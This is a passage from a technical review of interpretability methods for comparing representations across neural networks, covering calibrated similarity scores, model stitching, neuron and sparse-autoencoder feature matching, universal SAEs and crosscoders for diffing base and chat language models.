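The paper's solution is to measure the chance score directly. Researchers shuffle the rows of Y, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

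max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. If s is 0.7 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.5. When researchers report the highest score over many layers, they must apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the highest shuffled score too.

Networks A and B show why a baseline is necessary. The average CKA with A over all 24 orderings of B's four rows is 0.49, so the original score of 0.47 is no better than chance. A sixth of the orderings give a perfect score of 1, so four inputs are too few to establish any similarity by this test.

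The paper applied calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes distance's from 0.89 to 0.39. Mutual nearest neighbours, which measures the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance score is about 1 per cent, whatever the width of the layers.

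The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, according to which the representations of capable models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in their overall arrangement. It presents this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours. The same pattern appeared with video and text, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend. Calibration by simple shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so inputs that come in groups, such as several frames from one film, need shuffles that account for the groups.

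You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the contrast between local and global. They point out that mutual nearest neighbours considers only which inputs are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly. The two measures therefore differ in more than scale. To separate these differences, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common:

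|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and all 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance. The researchers then required the models to agree on the length of each shared link or the distance to each shared neighbour. They gave each one a weight of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the two distances after scaling, and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but 0.39 when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the local score kept 39 per cent of its original value and the global score 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6 per cent. Lower scores are inevitable with a stricter test, so the more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened.

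This supports a broader form of convergence than the Aristotelian hypothesis, but at least half of the spanning tree's links are local, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. This may help explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs (0.968). You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

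Calibration also doesn't show why the remaining agreement exists. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate all their representations. More optimistically, they suggest that learning systems may arrive at similar solutions because they face common constraints. Calibrated scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because shuffling the rows destroys the agreement in either case.

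### The choice of inputs

Similarity measures don't require predefined concepts, but someone still has to choose the inputs. Suppose one network represents only kind and another represents only colour. On the four inputs (a red animal, a blue animal, a red vehicle and a blue vehicle), their CKA is 0. If we show them only the red animal and the blue vehicle, it is 1, because kind and colour now divide the inputs in the same way.

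*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a mimic effect, in which two systems that use different features get a high RSA score because those features vary together in the inputs. It also describes a modulation effect, in which the same two systems look similar on one set of inputs and different on another.

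They produced both effects in image networks. They trained a VGG-16 network to sort ordinary photographs into ten classes and measured the distances between the classes in its representation. They then added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, positioned by class so that classes close together in the first network's representation had pixels close together in the picture. A second network trained on these pictures learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified the modified pictures perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel.

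On the modified pictures, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, or related in the opposite way. The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each picture matched the recordings as well as one trained on natural images.

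These experiments show that a high score can be misleading, but not how often. The researchers placed the pixels deliberately, and testing the networks on unmodified pictures was enough to reveal the difference. But Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar confounds are likely in ordinary datasets, because the categories are hierarchical. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture could therefore both place dogs near cats and far from ships.

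As with named concepts, a human taxonomy can determine the result, here because people choose the pictures. An input set with equal numbers of animals and vehicles makes that distinction important, even if the measure never receives the labels. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing networks on several input sets, including some that separate properties that usually occur together, such as pictures of cats with the texture of an elephant's skin. But they have to decide which properties to separate, so they need predefined concepts again.

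### Testing the measures on known differences

One way to choose between measures is to test them on networks that differ in known ways. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do.

They first deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that varied least, and checked when each measure showed a larger change than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts. CKA did not pass this threshold until they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Procrustes distance reached its threshold at about 85 per cent, when accuracy was 70. Projection-weighted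 CCA (PWCCA), which gives less weight to minor directions than ordinary CCA, reached it at about 55 per cent, when accuracy was 75. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random start. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts as less similar to each other than to any other layer in their own model.

For a more systematic test, the researchers took the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference. They measured how far every other representation was from it, then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy. A higher correlation means that the measure better tracks how well the networks perform.

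| What varied, and the accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start; probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted directions and random start; probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run; misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
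| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training run; corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was always close to the best measure in the first three rows, so it is worth reporting alongside CKA. In the third row, the researchers computed the distances from ordinary sentences, not the misleading ones, so differences on familiar inputs can give some warning of different behaviour on unfamiliar ones. This warning is unreliable, however. In the last three rows, networks that differed more in how well they handled antonyms, numbers or corrupted photographs were not much further apart on any of the measures.

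Ding and colleagues tested only a few kinds of network and a few abilities. ReSi, a later and larger benchmark from the group that wrote the Klabunde survey, covers graph, language and vision networks, and no measure was best across all of them. The digit experiment described above is a newer test of the same type, and it includes a difference that CKA, RSA and Procrustes all missed.

### Model stitching

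Model stitching compares two networks by joining them and testing how well the result performs, rather than by scoring the geometry of their representations. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train a simple layer between them. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as the second network did, a simple layer can turn the first network's representation into one that the second network's later layers can use.

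Stitching A to B's later layers is easy because a linear connecting layer can turn A's representation into B's, so stitching, like CCA, misses the difference in emphasis between them. But it would catch the problem with easy features. If A's later layers report both kind and colour, and we feed them from a network that represents only kind, accuracy on colour falls to 50 per cent, even though the CKA score for these two networks was 0.97.

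Stitching takes much more computation than CKA, which needs only the activations, because each pair of layers requires a new training run. The result also depends on direction, since a network that represents both properties can feed one that uses only kind, but the reverse may fail. Covering every pair of layers in both directions would take 288 runs for two 12-layer networks. Researchers also need a task, labelled data and access to the second network's later layers, so they cannot stitch a network to a set of brain recordings.

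A successful stitch can mislead for the same reason as a successful probe. A flexible enough connecting layer can compute a feature that the first network does not represent explicitly. Even a linear layer may learn to produce activations that give the right answers but that the second network would never produce itself. Correlations in the input set can also mislead. If every animal in the data is red and every vehicle is blue, a network that represents only whether something is an animal or a vehicle will pass the test for colour.

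## Extracting features from each network and matching them

A similarity score doesn't identify what two networks share. To find out, researchers can extract features from each network separately, run both networks on the same dataset, and look for pairs of features that respond to the same inputs.

Suppose the two dictionaries give X ≈ Z₁D₁ and Y ≈ Z₂D₂. The rows of D₁ and D₂ are directions in different activation spaces, so we usually can't compare them directly. But Z₁ and Z₂ both have one row per input, so we can correlate one feature's strengths (a column of Z₁) with another's (a column of Z₂) even if the networks have different widths.

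Correlation ignores scale, so if we treat each neuron in networks A and B as a feature, the first neurons of the two networks have a correlation of 1, and so do the second neurons. The features match perfectly, although the networks' CKA is 0.47.

### Neurons that recur across networks

Single neurons are the simplest features to match because they require no extraction. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image networks based on AlexNet from different random starts and correlated their units over ImageNet's validation images. Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but 17 per cent of units in the first convolutional layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 per cent in the third, 92 per cent in the fourth and 75 per cent in the fifth.

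The researchers then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of units in different networks often cover the same subspace but divide it differently. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. The 92 per cent in the fourth layer is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned different things there.

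*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight image models with different architectures and training objectives, including three image generators. A generator produced 1,600 pictures, which the other models processed. The method paired two neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches, and grouped neurons that responded alike. It typically found about 50 shared concepts. Some were objects or parts, such as a person's head or hand, but others were contours and shading, which a list of objects would leave out.

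Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such neurons in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Under their stricter rule, each neuron had to be the other's single best match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls by half or more. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from does not explain the growth.

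Dravid and colleagues suggest that a neuron recurs across networks when a single important feature accounts for most of its activity. Neurons that mix several features are harder to match because each network can mix them differently. If so, many unmatched neurons may contain features that the networks share, which is a reason to extract features before matching them.

### How the matching rule changes the result

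Suppose we rotate network A's activations by 30 degrees, which need not change what the network computes. Its two neurons now have activations of 1.73k − 0.5c and k + 0.87c, where k is kind and c is colour. Network B still has one neuron for each property. The table shows how several rules match the rotated neurons to B's.

| Rule | First neuron's match | Second neuron's match | Matched at a threshold of 0.7 |
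|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation, repeats allowed | Kind, 0.96 | Kind, 0.76 | 2 of 2 |
| Best one-to-one assignment | Kind, 0.96 | Colour, 0.65 | 1 of 2 |
| Mutual best match | Kind, 0.96 | None | 1 of 2 |
| Linear regression on both of B's neurons | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |

If we allow repeats, both of A's neurons have a match but B's colour neuron is left out. The share of matched features can therefore depend on which network we start from. One-to-one matching avoids repeats but can force poor pairs. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network uses six filters for faces and another uses five. The sixth filter may be paired with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces equally well.

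Regression is the most lenient matching rule because it can combine neurons. It shows that B contains everything in the rotated A, but not that the networks divide that content into the same units. Like a probe, it must also be tested on held-out inputs.

The threshold also affects how many neurons match. At 0.6, the one-to-one rule would match both neurons, while the mutual rule would still match only one. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies language models before and after some of their weights are removed, reports results for three rules at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Reporting all three makes it easier to tell whether a conclusion depends on the rule. The paper uses mutual best matches at 0.7 as its main measure because that rule is the most conservative of the three.

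### RSVC

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a four-step method that extracts features from both networks but uses regression to compare them.

1. **Extract the features.** For each image class, such as "barbell", the researchers collect the pictures that a network assigns to that class and cut each picture into 16 patches. They factorise the network's activations for these patches into X ≈ Z₁D₁, with ten features per class and no negative strengths. They do the same for the second network, then compute both networks' feature strengths on the combined set of patches.
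2. **Predict the strengths.** They use the second network's activations, Y, to predict the first network's feature strengths. The weights W minimise

   (1/n)‖YW − Z₁‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

   where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty favours predictions that use few neurons.
3. **Correlate prediction with truth.** On new pictures, they correlate each feature's predicted strength with its actual strength. The result is the feature's similarity score. They then repeat the process in the other direction.
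4. **Put the prediction back.** They replace one column of Z₁ with its predicted values, multiply by D₁ to rebuild the first network's activations, and run its final classification layer. They measure how much the activations, the class probabilities and the chosen class change.

The regression uses all of the second network's activations, not just its ten extracted features. This matters if one network's dictionary has a single feature for a dog's ears and snout while the other has a separate feature for each. Matching the features directly would give a low correlation, even though both networks contain the same information. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that direct matching usually gave lower scores than regression, and they use direct matching only for quick comparisons of many layers.

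They also predict each network's features from its own activations, since even this prediction may be imperfect. Suppose a dictionary for network B has one feature for each of the four inputs. The "red animal" feature has a strength of 1 for the red animal and 0 for the others. The best linear prediction from A's activations has a correlation of 0.82 with these strengths, because a linear readout can add kind and colour but cannot detect their combination. The best linear prediction from B's own activations also reaches only 0.82, so A's score doesn't mean that A lacks anything B has. For the same reason, the replacement test compares the second network's prediction with the first network's prediction of its own feature.

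#### A planted difference

To check that RSVC could find a known difference, the researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70 per cent of pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped identify that species. In the second's, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help tell them apart. The researchers then tested both networks on pictures in which every eider had a square. They cut these pictures into patches, so only some of the inputs contained the square.

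RSVC extracted a feature from the first network that responded mainly to the pink square. Predicting this feature from the second network gave a similarity score close to 0. Two other eider features, one for black and white plumage and one for water, had high scores. RSVC therefore identified the planted difference without making the networks look different in general. The square appeared in both networks' training data, so the result concerns what they learned to represent. The test was easy, however, because the square looked the same in every picture and had nothing to do with birds.

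#### Differences between ordinary networks

The researchers then compared the last layer before classification in four pairs of networks. One pair was ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Another was two larger transformers, one pretrained with DINO and the other with MAE. Most features had medium to high similarity scores, above 0.6. Networks predicted their own features much better than each other's, so features that score 0.6 could still differ in real ways.

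Replacing a feature that was important to the network's decision with a poor prediction of it changed the class probabilities and sometimes the chosen class, whereas replacing an unimportant feature had almost no effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the differences in behaviour to features of medium similarity and medium importance. In three of the four pairs, they also found several features that were important to one network but hard to predict from the other.

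One such feature in ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. When the researchers predicted it from ViT-S, they overestimated it for pictures of weight plates and underestimated it for pictures with hands, people or squat racks. This suggests that ViT-S represents gym equipment but has no separate feature for the act of lifting it. ViT-S was still slightly more accurate on ImageNet (81.3 per cent versus 79.8), so a missing feature need not be a defect. The test covered only one layer and linear predictions, so ViT-S might represent the action elsewhere or in another form.

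When the researchers fine-tuned the DINO model twice on bird photographs with different random seeds, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.89. The average similarity between DINO and MAE was 0.80 with either seed. About half of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore appeared even without a change in pretraining.

Feature similarity also doesn't track ability closely. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 without 169 classes of waterbirds, then retrained only its final layer on all the birds. It reached 25 per cent accuracy, compared with 34 per cent for a network trained on every class, but had only slightly more dissimilar features.

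#### The labels that remain

RSVC doesn't need labels for features, but it does need classes, which people chose when they made the dataset. It groups pictures by the class each network predicts. Using predicted rather than correct classes has the advantage of including pictures that a network wrongly classifies as barbells, for example. But the method still searches for features within a class, such as "barbell" or "strawberry", not across all pictures at once.

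RSVC looks for features within each class, so it can miss a feature that hardly varies there. Suppose networks A and B sort the four inputs into animals and vehicles. Within the animal class, kind is the same for every input and only colour varies. A constant can't be correlated with anything, so RSVC could compare the networks' features for colour but not for kind, even though kind accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in A. If the classes were red and blue instead, RSVC could compare the features for kind but not for colour. The criticism of fixed vocabularies therefore applies to RSVC in a weaker form, because people still choose the classes in which it looks for features, though not the features themselves.

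### Matching sparse autoencoder features in language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched SAE features across language models without dividing the inputs into classes. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most highly with its own. The two models had to share a tokenizer so that both would split the text into the same tokens.

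They then dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that had no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs, with a range of roughly 10 to 30 per cent.

Finally, they tested whether the remaining features had a similar arrangement in both models. They put each model's decoder directions into a matrix, with one row per feature instead of one row per input, so that paired features were in corresponding rows. They compared the matrices using RSA and SVCCA, a version of CCA that first removes directions with little variance. As a baseline, they paired the same features at random.

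For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above its baseline of 0.0004. The paired features therefore have much in common after a linear transformation, but the distances between features within each model are much less alike. Correlated activations don't guarantee a high SVCCA. In some comparisons, pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 had an SVCCA of only 0.03.

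The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but it uses only the features that survived the filters. A score of 0.70 describes the arrangement of this selected minority of features, not 70 per cent agreement between the models. Showing how many features match by chance would require a different baseline. Chance matches are a particular concern for rare features, because two features that each activate on only one token in the sample have a correlation of 1 if it is the same token.

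Lan and colleagues also compared the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with a version that had random weights. Only about 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters, and the similarity scores were very low. This helps to rule out the text alone as the source of the similarity. However, the researchers trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, far fewer than the roughly 8 billion used for the public ones. In their other experiments with SAEs trained this way, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs passed, so it is fairer to compare the 1 per cent with that range than with the usual 20 per cent.

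Features can be matched even between networks with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. For each of the 24,576 features in a Pythia SAE, it recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens. Because matches can repeat, one broad Mamba feature could be the best match for many Pythia features.

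### What a failed match can mean

A feature may go unmatched because the other network lacks it, as with the pink square, because the other dictionary has split it into several parts, or because one of the dictionaries is poor.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out what happens to the correlation after a split. Suppose that one SAE has a feature with strength z on each input. Another SAE divides the inputs into groups and has a separate feature for each group, with strength z inside the group and 0 outside it. Let m be the average of z² over all inputs, and mᵢ the part of this average that comes from group i. If we calculate the correlation without subtracting the means, the original feature's correlation with part i is

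mᵢ / √(m · mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m).

If the other dictionary splits a feature into two equal parts, each part has a correlation of 0.71 with the original feature. With four parts the correlation is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore just accept a feature split in two and reject one split in four, even though the other dictionary represents the whole feature both times. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, but this formula uses only feature strengths, so it also applies across networks that receive the same inputs.

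Splitting can make A and B look unrelated. Suppose A's dictionary has features for animal, vehicle, red and blue, while B's has one feature for each of the four inputs. Both dictionaries reconstruct their network's activations exactly. But the highest ordinary correlation between a feature in A and a feature in B is 0.58, so no features would match at a threshold of 0.7. If B's dictionary had the same kind of features as A's, all four would match perfectly.

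A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, an "animal" feature might not respond to red animals because a "red animal" feature represents both properties. It would then be a poor match for another network's "animal" feature that responds to every animal.

To allow for these cases, Suvorikova and colleagues let each feature have several partial matches. They weight each feature by its average squared strength, then distribute that weight among the other dictionary's features so that as much as possible goes to similar ones. When a feature splits into two equal parts in their model, half its weight goes to each. This is more informative than recording two weak matches, although researchers still have to choose what counts as similar. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same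 direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have unrelated directions.

Poor extraction can also leave features unmatched. This probably explains the low survival rate for the SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens, since public SAEs for the same small models had far more surviving pairs. The number of features extracted also matters. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 features per class instead of 10 from the same networks, the number of dissimilar features rose disproportionately. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn different features.

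Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failed match by predicting the unmatched feature from the other network's full activations, as RSVC does. In the example with the two dictionaries, B's activations predict A's "animal" feature perfectly, so the dictionaries caused the failed match. If the prediction fails, the other network may lack the feature, or it may represent the feature nonlinearly or in another layer. Researchers should therefore check several layers, and repeat the extraction on the first network to see whether the feature reappears.

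Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *SharedSAE* that separate extraction accounts for some of the failures. They trained separate SAEs on four language models of about a billion parameters each, aligned the models' different tokens, and matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model. Several features could share the same match, so no one-to-one matching could have a higher average correlation. When they trained a single dictionary on all four models, the correlations between models were 1.8 times as high. The models therefore have more in common than the separate SAEs showed, although part of the increase may come from joint training, which favors features that work for every model.

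## Training one dictionary on several networks

Matching fails when two dictionaries divide the same content differently. Researchers can avoid this by training a joint dictionary on both networks at once. It has a single list of features, so a given column of Z refers to the same feature in every network, and only the directions in D differ. For networks A and B, four features are enough:

| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
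|---|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vehicle | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Red | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Blue | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

The red animal has a strength of 1 on "animal" and "red" and 0 on the other features. Adding the directions for those two features gives (2, 1) in A and (1, 2) in B, which exactly match the networks' activations. The table can be read as showing that both networks have the same features, but that the directions for kind are longer in A and those for colour are longer in B.

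### The universal sparse autoencoder

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on the final layers of three image networks. DINOv2 learned without labels, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and ViT learned to classify ImageNet images. Each row of activations came from one image patch, so they first resampled DINOv2's patches to cover the same areas as the other networks' patches. They also standardised the activations so that networks with larger values would not count for more.

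Each training step then works as follows:

1. Pick one network i at random and take its activations Xᵢ for a batch of patches.
2. Encode them with that network's own encoder, keeping only the K largest strengths for each patch: Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Xᵢ − bᵢ)).
3. Decode Z with every network's dictionary: X̂ⱼ = ZDⱼ.
4. Add up the errors over all the networks: L = Σⱼ ‖Xⱼ − ZDⱼ‖.
5. Adjust the encoder and dictionary of network i to reduce L.

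If DINOv2 is selected at a training step, the code is computed from DINOv2's activations alone but is used to reconstruct SigLIP's and ViT's as well. This pushes the encoder towards features that are useful for all three networks. Encoding every network at every step would take too much memory and computation, and training on random pairs of networks converged slowly.

The dictionary had 6,144 features. Its reconstructions had an R² (the share of the variance in the activations that they explain) of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for SAEs trained on each network separately. Reconstructing one network's activations from another's code gave lower but still positive scores for every pair. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the method on the same three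 networks and report an average of 0.61 within networks and 0.20 between them. A code from one network therefore carries some information about the others, but much less than it carries about its own.

### How universal the features were

A feature "fires" for a network when its strength on a patch exceeds a threshold. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's firings that come from network i, its firing entropy is

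H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 3.

This score is 1 if the feature fires equally often for all three networks and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 features scored 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 a feature would score if it fired equally often for two networks and never for the third. Few features scored below 0.2.

Entropy depends only on how often a feature fires for each network, so a feature could score 1 while firing on entirely different patches in each. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's firings for one network that coincide with firings for the other two on the same patch. Co-firing was between 50 and 80 per cent for roughly the 100 most important features, but the reported averages are lower, at 34 per cent for SigLIP, 33 for ViT and 27 for DINOv2. When a feature fires for one network, it therefore usually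 does not fire for both of the others on the same patch, even though all three use the same code.

The researchers also found that features that co-fired more often were more important. They defined a feature's importance as the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. Importance had a correlation with the number of co-firings of 0.63 over all features and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-firings. Part of this correlation is probably an artifact, because a feature that fires more often has more chances to co-fire and also a higher average strength. Using the proportion of firings that were co-firings, rather than the number, would have been a stricter test.

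Some features fired only for DINOv2, responding to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, slopes in the background and the top faces of boxes. This makes sense because DINOv2 is trained to represent different views of a picture consistently. A few features fired only for SigLIP, including one that responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star". The researchers identified these features from the patches that activated them most, and did not test whether they affect what the networks can do.

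### What "discovered" means for a joint dictionary

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each network and paired its features one-to-one with the universal ones by the cosine similarity of their directions. At a threshold of 0.5, 23 per cent of the universal features had a match in the SAE for SigLIP, 26 per cent in the one for DINOv2 and 38 per cent in the one for ViT. Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no matches. They conclude that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training.

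Most of the universal features had no match in the separate SAEs, even at a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5, which allows two directions to be 60 degrees apart. There are at least three possible explanations. Separate training may have failed to recover real features, as the researchers suggest. Joint training may have produced compromises, such as a direction halfway between two features that one network keeps apart. Or the unmatched features may reflect the ordinary variation between any two SAEs.

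The random vectors cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better baseline would be the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network from different random starts. If that were also about 30 per cent, joint training would have changed little, but if it were 80 per cent, most of the universal features would be partly due to the joint objective. Until someone measures this overlap, it is safer to say that the method learned features that help reconstruct the activations of all three networks than that it discovered features each network already had.

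The evidence is better for the most widely shared features. For the 1,000 features that co-fired most, the average cosine similarity with the matched feature in each model's separate SAE was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

### Crosscoders

A universal SAE gives each network its own code for an input, so a difference between networks can show up as a feature that fires for one network but not the other. A crosscoder computes a single code from both networks' activations. Both reconstructions use the same feature strengths, so any difference has to appear in the decoder directions.

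Researchers therefore sort a crosscoder's features by the lengths of these directions. If feature j has direction dⱼᴬ in network A and dⱼᴮ in network B, its relative decoder norm is

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means only A uses the feature, near 0 means only B does, and near 0.5 means both use it about equally. In the four-input example, "animal" and "vehicle" score 0.67 and "red" and "blue" score 0.33. Both networks represent all four features, so the score reflects how strongly each network represents a feature as well as whether it does.

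The training objective makes features exclusive to one network harder to learn than shared ones. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that accounts for variance v in each of two networks reduces the total error by 2v, so a concept found in only one network must account for 2v there to be equally useful. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* provides direct evidence of this bias from artificial data whose true concepts were known. Every type of crosscoder trained on that data learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

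Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report a related problem. They trained two small language models on the same billion tokens, one dense and one a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers took this to mean that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

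The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the coordinates of independently trained models need not line up. If we rotate network B's representations by a quarter turn, its "animal" direction has a cosine of 0 with network A's, but the feature still separates animals from vehicles in both networks.

Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a version in which they designated some features as shared and gave each of these the same direction in both models, so their cosines are about 1 by construction. Some of the other features that the crosscoder classed as shared had a cosine of about −1, which unrelated coordinates would not easily explain. These features may correct the designated ones. If one model needs direction a and the other needs b, a designated feature can supply the average, (a + b)/2, to both, and another feature can add (a − b)/2 in the first model and subtract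 it in the second. This other feature has the same length in both models, so it is classed as shared based on its norms, although it encodes a difference between the models.

Their counts also depend on the threshold they chose. They report 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, counting a feature as exclusive if its direction in one model is less than 60 per cent as long as in the other. By that rule, kind would be exclusive to A and colour to B, because each direction is half as long in the other network.

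### Shared features mistaken for exclusive ones

The opposite mistake can occur too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat. Earlier crosscoders kept their codes sparse with a penalty on the strength of each feature times the length of its directions:

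penalty = λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖),

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is called an L1 penalty, and it can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

Complete shrinkage can make a shared feature appear exclusive to one model. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 1 and that reconstructing a model's activations perfectly would require a direction of length a. The crosscoder chooses the length t that minimises (a − t)² + λt, where λ sets the penalty on length. This gives t = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a direction of length 2 in the chat model shrinks to 1.5, but a direction of length 0.4 in the base model shrinks to zero, so the feature appears exclusive to the chat model.

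The second is latent decoupling, in which the base model's reconstruction represents the concept with other features. A concept can be represented by one shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models, or by a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with directions of length 1 each. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of exclusive features, one in each model, that point in the same direction. The directions can be meaningfully compared by cosine because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

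To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fitted the base activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. The test reveals shrinkage when applied to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling when applied to the part it did rebuild.

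Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active features for each batch of inputs. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed. BatchTopK does not directly shrink the feature directions, and a duplicated feature takes up two of the active places in a batch instead of one.

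They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model and ranked them by decoder norm. Over nine tokens near the start of each reply, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more influential features.

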